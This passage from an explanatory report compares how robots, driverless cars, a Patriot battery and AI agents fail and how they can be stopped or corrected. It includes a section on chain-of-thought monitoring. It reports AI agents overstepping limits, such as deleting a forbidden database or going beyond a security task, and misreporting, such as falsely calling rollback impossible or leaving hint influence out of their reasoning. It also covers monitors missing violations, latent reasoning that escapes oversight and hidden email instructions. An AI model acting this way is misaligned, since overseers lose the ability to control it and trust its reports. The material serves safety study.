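In an invented example, a two-fingered gripper lifts a half-kilogram cup, which gravity pulls down with a force of about 4.9 newtons. Each finger presses on the cup with 6 newtons. The friction coefficient, μ, is the ratio of the greatest friction force to the pressing force, so the two fingers can hold up to 2 × μ × 6 newtons.

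- **In the simulator:** μ is 0.5, so the fingers can hold 6 newtons and the cup stays up.
- **With a wet cup:** μ is 0.3, so they can hold only 3.6 newtons and the cup slips.

Even if the engineers ran 1,000 simulated trials with the cup in different places and all of them succeeded, the trials would provide no evidence about wet cups, because every trial would use the same value of μ.

A common remedy is to vary the uncertain quantities between simulated trials. If μ ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot would learn to press with at least 4.9 / (2 × 0.3), or about 8.2 newtons. That force would hold the wet cup, though it might crush a paper one. The remedy works only for quantities the engineers thought to vary.

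A physical failure like this slip can also leave little time to correct it. Friction supports 3.6 newtons of the cup's 4.9-newton weight, so the cup accelerates downwards at 1.3 / 0.5 = 2.6 metres per second squared. If it leaves the fingers after sliding 2 centimetres, the slip lasts about 0.12 seconds. A hand with touch sensors could detect the movement and tighten its grip in that time, but a person watching could not react fast enough.

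Trials on real robot arms avoid the simulation gap, but people have to set up each trial, so there are often too few to compare two policies. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent. If another policy succeeds in 15 of 20, the interval runs from 51 to 91 per cent, so the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90 and 80 per cent, testers need about 200 trials of each policy.

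A success rate also doesn't show why trials failed. Picking up the wrong cup and dropping the right one both count as failures for a robot arm, but they need different repairs. Picking up the wrong cup is a discrete mistake, and better grip control won't correct it.

Simulations can also miss failures of driverless cars. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the reconstructions start from situations that human drivers got into, so they can't reveal new situations that the software might create.

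### Waymo's crash record on city streets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95 per cent lower than the estimate for human drivers. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

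The improvement varies by city and type of crash. It was 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. A car has less control over whether the vehicle behind it stops in time than over whether it hits the one ahead.

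The comparison is limited because it combines results from many versions of the software. It also gives no separate figure for deaths, because even 271 million miles are too few to compare death rates reliably. Still, an 82 per cent reduction over this distance is strong evidence that the cars have been much safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

Physical parts can fail as well. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The one it considered most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

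The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison. The crash record therefore couldn't show whether the cars were ready for freeway driving. In 2026, the cars repeatedly made the same kind of mistake on freeways.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes the two incidents that led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

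NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists 13 cases from the spring in which Waymo cars failed to heed road closures. Six cars drove past signs that a ramp was closed in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between the cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

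*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report on the November recall filings, records eight more cases of the problem between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. None of these 11 cases caused a collision or an injury.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one covering closed lanes and the other covering police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo had completed the update for hand signals but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

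The cars violated the requirement to stay out of closed lanes in the construction zones. The filings describe no skidding, late braking or inaccurate steering there, so they do not suggest that the cars had trouble controlling their motion. A barrier function for braking might have stayed above zero throughout, because a closed lane can be free of obstacles.

Some of these cases may not have been classification errors. NHTSA's filing gives two possible causes for the spring incidents, joined by "and/or". The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might have identified the closed lane correctly and still driven into it to avoid a merging lorry, for example, which better cameras would not prevent. The filing doesn't break down the cases by cause, so nobody outside the company can tell which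 was more common.

The recall over hand signals involves a third kind of error. In May, a car reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong, the car recognised the officer's signal to stop and obeyed it, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep obeying a signal once the officer was out of sight.

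This fault was in the change from one mode to another. The warehouse robot's automaton has the same weakness, because it leaves its waiting mode whenever the way is clear. To obey a police officer, the system has to store the officer's last signal as part of its state and wait until the officer gives a new one.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar fault, in which Waymo's driverless cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but set off again before the lights went out. Waymo had already updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after it.

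Some earlier errors were closer to pure failures of perception. Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect thin objects such as chains, and at least seven low-speed crashes followed between 2022 and 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The table compares these five recalls.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Where the fault lay |
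| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Detecting objects |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Set off too early after stopping for a school bus | Deciding when to leave a stop |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Recognising the zone, ranking hazards, or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Mainly recognising the closure |
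| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against an officer's signal | Keeping the signal in force |

All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they can fail in similar ways. Seven cars made a similar mistake on one day in May, whereas seven human drivers would probably have read the cones differently. Shared software also meant that Waymo could update every car within two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. However, the November incidents show that a quick update does not always work.

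### A clock that lost a third of a second

The failure of a Patriot missile battery in 1991 is harder to classify as discrete or continuous, because a digital computer failed by drifting. On 25 February, during the Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, traced the failure to a clock calculation.

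The computer counted time in tenths of a second. The count was a whole number, so it was exact. To convert it to seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1, and a binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly. Written in binary, the number is

0.0001100110011…

with the last four digits repeating for ever, much as one third does in decimal. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the computer kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20), which is too small by about one part in a million. The error then built up as follows:

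- Each tenth of a second, the converted time fell behind by 0.1 × 2^−20, or about 0.000000095 seconds.
- In 100 hours, the clock counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths.
- The total error was 3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^−20, or about 0.34 seconds.

The radar used a missile's speed and the time since the last detection to predict where the missile would appear next. It then searched only a limited area around that point. GAO calculated that after 100 hours, this area was 687 metres from where it should have been.

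Skeel noticed that rounding alone doesn't explain this. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, so nearly all of the error cancels if both times come from the same inaccurate conversion. For two pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about 2 millimetres.

The error stopped cancelling because of a partial correction to the software. To cope with fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine, but they inserted it in only some of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full 0.34-second error remained.

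On 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, a simple calculation would have shown that this happened after about 20 hours, but nobody at the office did it. Officials assumed that no one ran a battery for that long, because the designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours.

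On 21 February, the office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The battery never engaged the missile because the search area was in the wrong place. The Patriot might have missed anyway, since Skeel notes serious doubts about its ability to hit Scuds at all.

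### Which contrasts hold up

These cases support the expectation that a small discrete change can have a large effect. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks with random names, one deletion emptied a database, and a few missing calls to a routine increased an error from millimetres to hundreds of metres.

The best clue to how a failure will begin is probably not whether a system is digital or physical, but whether a quantity that somebody measures gets steadily worse beforehand. The recorded failures don't support the idea that digital systems fail without warning while physical ones drift. The error in the Patriot's search area grew in a straight line for four days, and simple arithmetic would have been enough to predict when it would matter. Waymo's cars moved smoothly, but their failures began with abrupt decisions. A car that misreads a row of cones may show no sign of trouble until it enters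 the lane.

Ease of recovery depends more on what a system affects than on whether it is digital. Lemkin got his data back because a copy existed. A restart would have corrected the Patriot's clock, but it could not have helped the soldiers after the Scud hit.

The cases can't show which kind of system fails more often, because US law requires carmakers to report safety defects, even ones they have already fixed, while METR could only gather agent incidents that people had documented. The table compares the individual failures, including the invented wet cup example.

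| Failure | Trigger | Onset | Warning signs | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model loses planning ability | New names for the same problem | Immediate | Lower scores when testers rename the symbols | VAL rejects the plan, and the model can try again |
| Agent deletes a shared file in a test | A goal that leaves out other teams' needs | One command | Cheating rates in earlier tests; the agent's own report may omit it | Restore a copy, if one exists |
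| Replit agent deletes a live database | A command the user had forbidden | One command | No intermediate stage to notice | Rollback, though the agent reported that this was impossible |
| Gripper drops a wet cup | Less friction than in the simulator | About 0.12 seconds | Slipping, if the hand can sense it | Grip harder before the cup leaves the fingers |
| Waymo cars enter closed lanes | A missed closure or a wrong priority | One driving decision | Thirteen similar cases in April and May | Pause and update, then a second pause when the problem returned |
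| Waymo car ignores an officer | Passing vehicles hide the officer | When the junction clears | Similar early starts at school buses | Update for the whole fleet |
| Patriot battery misses a Scud | Rounding of 0.1 and an incomplete correction | Steady drift over 100 hours | Measured drift two weeks earlier | A restart of 60 to 90 seconds, which nobody carried out in time |

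## Stopping, limiting and correcting a running system

Engineers and AI researchers use the word "controllable" for at least three properties. In control theory, a system is controllable if its inputs can steer its state anywhere. In the theory of discrete systems, it is controllable if a supervisor can keep its behaviour within set limits. In debates about AI, the word usually means that people can halt or correct the system. A system can have one of these properties and lack another. If a driverless car's computer can bring it to any position and speed, a control theorist would call the car controllable even if its passengers could not stop it.

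### Steering the state

IEEE's *Controllability* credits Rudolf Kalman with formalising the control-theory meaning of "controllability" in 1960. A system is controllable under Kalman's definition, as Gilbert (1963) quotes it, if some control action can take it from any starting state to any desired state in a finite time.

For linear systems there is a simple test. Write the equations as

s′ = As + Bu,

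where s is the list of n state variables and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the variables affect one another, and B describes how the input affects them directly. Now put the columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(n−1)B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions.

The warehouse robot has two variables, position x and speed v, with x′ = v and v′ = u. The command u changes the speed directly but not the position, so B = (0, 1). Multiplying by A gives AB = (1, 0), because speed changes position. B and AB are independent, so the rank is 2 and the robot is controllable.

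Suppose instead that two robots on parallel tracks receive the same speed command, so x₁′ = u and x₂′ = u. Here B = (1, 1) and AB = (0, 0), so the rank is only 1. The command can move both robots together but cannot change the distance between them.

The test does not limit the robot's path. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from a shelf, moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and needs a metre to stop. Some command will bring it to rest 0.4 metres from the shelf, but the robot would first travel half a metre into the shelf and then reverse.

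Control theory also identifies a limit on what people can learn by testing a machine from outside. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. Experiments with commands and sensor readings will therefore not reveal that a component overheats by itself if no command affects it and no sensor measures it.

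### What a supervisor can block

A supervisor in the discrete theory watches the events in a system and can block some of them. It can stop a robot from entering a cell, for example, but it can't stop a person from stepping out of an aisle. Engineers call the events it can block controllable and the others uncontrollable. In the original theory, a supervisor also can't force an event to happen.

Let L be the set of event sequences that the system can produce without a supervisor, and K the set that the engineers want to allow, including the beginning of every allowed sequence. A supervisor can enforce K only if the following condition holds:

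If s is in K, e is an uncontrollable event, and s followed by e is in L, then s followed by e is also in K.

In other words, the supervisor must never need to block an event that it can't block. If the engineers' first choice of K fails this condition, they can look for a smaller one. In the standard result, from *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of sequences within the legal ones.

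Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a junction with an aisle. It can cross fast, at 2 metres per second, or slowly, at 0.5. The only rule is that nobody may step out in front of a fast robot. That leaves four sequences to consider:

| Sequence | Legal? | Can the supervisor allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot crosses slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Robot crosses slowly, person steps out | Yes: it can stop in 11 centimetres | Yes |
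| Robot crosses fast | Yes | No |
| Robot crosses fast, person steps out | No | No |

The supervisor has to block the robot from crossing junctions fast, even though crossing fast breaks no rule by itself. Afterwards, the supervisor could prevent the illegal sequence only by blocking the person, which it cannot do. The largest set of sequences it can enforce makes the robot cross junctions slowly and lets it drive fast everywhere else.

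A machine's motion also creates uncontrollable events. At 2 metres per second, no supervisor can block the event "the robot rolls on for another metre", so the robot has to slow down before it reaches the junction. Whether the condition holds also depends on which events the engineers list. If they forget that people can step out of the aisle, the condition holds for the fast crossing too, and the engineers can't detect the omission from the proof.

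### Shields for discrete actions

Supervisors of this kind can also restrict learned policies. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, and nothing in the method guarantees that the policy is safe. A shield is a separate program that removes unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a version that works before the policy chooses:

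1. The shield reads the current state.
2. It lists the available actions and removes every action that would violate the safety specification.
3. The policy chooses one of the remaining actions.
4. The system carries out the action, and the cycle starts again.

The second step has to account for later consequences, because an action that causes no immediate harm is still unsafe if it leads to a state from which nothing can prevent harm.

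Many policies assign a probability to each action, so a shield that blocks some actions has to redistribute their probability among the rest. Suppose a policy would go forward with probability 0.7, turn left with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.1. If the shield blocks "forward", it divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.3, so the robot turns left with probability 2/3 and waits with probability 1/3. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives this rule, along with a default policy for states where the shield finds no safe action. It also notes that an inaccurate shield can discard actions that were safe and even optimal.

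When the outcomes of actions depend on chance, a shield can block actions whose risk is above a threshold. In one test environment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava. The software generates a model of the environment and computes the risk of every action in every state. The researchers trained policies with thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the shield kept the agent at a minimum distance from the lava that depended on the threshold. In another environment, where an adversary could catch the agent, they set the threshold at zero and the shield assumed the worst possible adversary. This let the agent learn its task without also having to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture.

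Small risks add up over many steps. Suppose each step along the edge of the lava carries a 0.5 per cent risk of slipping in, and an agent that doesn't slip can always walk away safely. A shield that checked each action separately and blocked only those with a risk above 1 per cent would allow every step, although the risk over 100 steps would be 39 per cent.

Shields are also subject to state explosion. According to *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the computation needed for a complete shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions, so the method suits only small environments. The paper proposes computing only what the agent needs next. While a robot drives along a corridor, for example, the shield can compute which turns will be safe at the coming junction, allowing for every movement other robots might make in the meantime.

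### Filters for continuous commands

A shield can't list every possible braking force, so engineers guard continuous commands with a barrier function. In the usual form, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, a filter receives the command u₀ that the ordinary controller wants to send and replaces it with the solution of

min ‖u − u₀‖² subject to h′ ≥ −αh.

The first part keeps the new command u as close as possible to u₀. The second part limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 3 metres may shrink by up to 3 metres per second, but a margin of 0.1 metres may shrink by only 0.1 metres per second. If h′ is never below −αh, then after t seconds h is at least its starting value times e^(−αt). Since e^(−αt) is always positive, a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

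For the warehouse robot without a reaction delay, the barrier function from the braking equations is h = d − v²/4, where d is the distance to a shelf. Its rate of change is h′ = −v − vu/2. Substituting this into the condition and solving for the acceleration gives

u ≤ 2αh/v − 2.

Several times a second, the filter measures d and v, works out this limit, and passes on u₀ if it is within the limit. Otherwise it sends the limit. The table shows four separate situations in which the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, the planner wants to keep that speed (u₀ = 0) and α is 1.

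| Distance to shelf | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m | 3 m | 1 m/s² | 0 |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

A larger α makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. With α = 4, it doesn't intervene until the shelf is 1.5 metres away. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar parameter to set how strongly a filter intervenes. The filter's guarantee holds under disturbances of limited size and covers recovery if the system leaves the safe set. A learned approximation can speed up the filter, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version.

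The filter keeps the robot safe but does not ensure that it reaches its goal. If a pillar stands between the robot and its goal, the smallest change to the command "drive straight on" may be to stop in front of the pillar, and the robot then stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points and cases where the filtered system circles for ever. Ames and colleagues put a Lyapunov condition, which draws the system towards its goal, into the same optimisation as the barrier condition.

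### A wrong model, or no safe command

Suppose worn brakes deliver only three-quarters of the deceleration the filter commands. The margin then shrinks faster than the filter allows for, so the proof no longer applies. But the filter measures the distance and speed again at each step and commands harder braking as the margin falls. In a step-by-step calculation with α = 1, the robot stays clear of the shelf because it began braking early enough to leave some force in reserve. With α = 4, it hits the shelf at about 0.8 metres per second.

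Sometimes no permitted command satisfies the condition. If a box falls 0.8 metres ahead of the robot at full speed, h is −0.2 metres and the condition with α = 1 requires a deceleration of 2.2 metres per second squared. The brakes can produce only 2, so the optimisation has no solution. If the filter only returned an error, the robot could keep driving at full speed. The filter therefore needs a fallback, and full braking is the obvious one because it at least makes the impact slower.

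Limits on brakes and motors can leave a safety filter with no command that meets its safety conditions, even where a collision is avoidable. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives checks that engineers can run in advance to find a region where the filter always has a solution. The checks apply to linear systems with certain kinds of safety limit.

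### Pausing and undoing software

Full braking is a reasonable fallback for a wheeled robot. Stopping a program is easier, because the operating system can suspend it between two instructions, without its cooperation, and keep its memory intact until it resumes. If someone saved a checkpoint (a copy of an earlier state), the operator can also restore it. The owner of a database that Replit's agent deleted recovered it this way.

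A rollback restores only the state saved in the checkpoint. Suppose an agent is paying 500 refunds and emailing each customer, and its operator notices after 200 that the amounts are wrong. Restoring the database removes the 200 entries, but it doesn't return the money or unsend the emails. The operator can ask for the money back and send corrections, but these are new actions and may not work.

The rollback can make things worse. The restored database contains no record of the 200 payments, so an agent that restarts from the checkpoint may pay them a second time. To prevent this, programmers can give every payment a unique number and have the bank reject any payment whose number it has already processed. Restoring a shared database also erases whatever other people have added since the checkpoint.

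In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, "the customer reads the email" is an uncontrollable event once the email has gone out, so the supervisor has to act on "send", for example by holding messages and payments in a queue until a person approves them or a set time passes. This slows the agent down, so it makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo.

### Cars that stopped in the road

A car on a motorway moves continuously, so it can't pause between one position and the next. When an automated car can't finish its trip, the usual goal is a minimal risk condition, which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. It is less clear where the car should stop. The examples in proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, range from stopping in the lane to driving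 to the nearest parking space.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that people don't usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe, while the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. But reaching the shoulder may mean crossing other lanes with a faulty sensor, so the car has to compare the danger of stopping where it is with the danger of moving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings.

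On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and that other drivers had to swerve around them.

The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

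Such a backlog can grow quickly. If ten people each need a minute to answer a request, together they can answer 600 an hour. If 720 requests arrive in an hour, 120 are still waiting at the end of it, and the next car has to wait 12 minutes. The real numbers are unknown because Waymo declined to give city officials the ratio of remote operators to cars.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it is probably counting stoppages too, given the size of the fleet. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered the emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their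 way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

Halting the cars also didn't give people on the street control over them. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer.

Stopping for confirmation is sensible for a single car at an unfamiliar junction, but it works badly when hundreds of cars do it at the same time, because each stopped car blocks others. Smith, a legal scholar, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. Smith also argues that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as still needing a human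 to take over.

Loss of communication would have been a harder problem, because a car that depends on remote advice can't get it without a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also affected mobile networks. Waymo has reduced that dependence somewhat. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage so that cars can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation, but the cars still need a connection to receive the notice.

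A stopped car still uses energy. In July 2026, holiday traffic in San Francisco held up Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from several years. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. But moving can be worse than standing still. In another case, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a driverless car then dragged the pedestrian underneath it. No fixed rule such as "always stop" or "always clear the lane" would have suited all of these cases.

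UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global UN rules for driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require the systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. In a power cut, that would include getting through a junction where the traffic lights are out, or moving out of other people's way.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

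Unlike a car, a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. It balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person who pressed the stop button.

A rough model of the robot is a weight 0.9 metres above its ankles, with all its joints locked except the ankles, which turn freely once the power is off. If the robot is leaning by 1 degree when the power goes off, it will be leaning by 30 degrees about 1.2 seconds later. If its knees give way as well, it will collapse differently and perhaps sooner.

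Kalman's test gives the same result, using the robot's angle of lean and how fast that angle is changing as the two variables. When the ankle motors have power, they directly change how fast the robot is leaning, and through that the angle, so the rank is 2 and the robot can recover its balance. When the emergency stop cuts the power, it removes the only input that could have kept the robot upright, so B and the rank are both zero.

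A safer procedure is to stop the task, keep the balance controller running, and have the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. This takes time, and it relies on the sensors, motors and software that may have caused the emergency. A backup battery protects against a power failure but not against a faulty balance controller. Until engineers solve this problem, the most dependable protection is probably to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

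Existing standards don't deal with the problem. BSI, the British standards body, explains in the proposal for a new standard that the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid in a home will need a different standard.

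## Language models and robot models: symbols outside, continuous numbers inside

A supervisor can block a dangerous action only if a person or program recognises the danger in time. People can read what goes into a language model and what comes out, but the computation in between consists of billions of operations on continuous numbers. In many robot models, the output is continuous too.

### One step of a language model

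Suppose the input is "The capital of France is". Software splits this into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of several thousand numbers set during training. The vectors pass through dozens of layers, which combine and change them with continuous functions. Researchers call each layer's output its activations.

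After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, s. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^s for each token by the sum of e^s over all tokens. If only three tokens had any chance, the result might be:

| Next token | Score s | e^s | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |
| a | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
| located | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |

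The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the input and starts again. Until the draw, a slight change in the activations changes the probabilities only slightly, but the draw can turn that slight change into a different token. Even if the program always takes the most probable token, two tokens may be so nearly tied that a rounding difference between two chips changes which one it picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

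A language model's output is a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, so programs can apply exact rules to it. They can check whether a reply is a legal chess move or whether Lean accepts a proof. They can also block forbidden tokens before the next token is drawn, by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest, as a shield does with a robot's actions.

The activations have no such rules. For example, nobody has specified what values the 3,000th number in layer 40 may take, because in general nobody knows what that number represents.

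### Why written reasoning is worth reading

Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This helps because, in a conventional model, information moves only forward through the layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a puzzle has 500 steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. Unless the model has a shortcut, it can't do all 500 steps in one pass. It has to write intermediate results as tokens, which go back in at the first layer.

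Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text, which people can read. The researcher Dhoot tested this by giving eleven models hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, but they had to write out their reasoning when using a hint took substantial computation.

The text can also show what kind of failure occurred. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2 per cent of runs in simulated security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model's reasoning, unlike the log of actions alone, showed that these runs were not simple misunderstandings, because it often described the limits of the task before the model went beyond them.

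But a model's written explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

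Even when a model has to write down its reasoning, it may leave out the information people care about. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between the steps a model took and why it gave a certain answer. For example, a model recommending a supplier might write out all its price calculations but never mention that an instruction hidden in an email made it favour that supplier.

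People can't read millions of these texts, so companies use another AI model as a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better in practical settings when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Exame reports an exception in which GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as AISI's monitor, missed 19 per cent of the logs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, but 51 per cent when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, and models from one family may miss the same problems, so it would be worth trying a monitor from another company.

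### Reasoning without words

A model can also do some of its reasoning without producing tokens. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary model turns its last vector into a token and feeds the token back in, while theirs feeds the vector back directly, several times, before it writes an answer. They call each of these vectors a continuous thought.

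A token chosen from 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. Much of that capacity may go unused, but the vector can represent more than one possible continuation. In one school maths problem, the answer was 3 × 3 × 60. When the researchers converted the first continuous thought into its most probable tokens, these included both 9 (3 × 3) and 180 (3 × 60), so the vector seemed to contain the first steps of two routes to the answer.

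The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared their accuracy:

| Task | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Continuous thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Logic puzzles that need a search | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Continuous thoughts worked worse on the mathematics and much better on the puzzles, where it helps to consider several paths at once. They make oversight harder in both cases because a monitor has no sentences to read. People can sometimes recover part of the content, as in the example with 9 and 180, but that problem was short and its intermediate results were already known.

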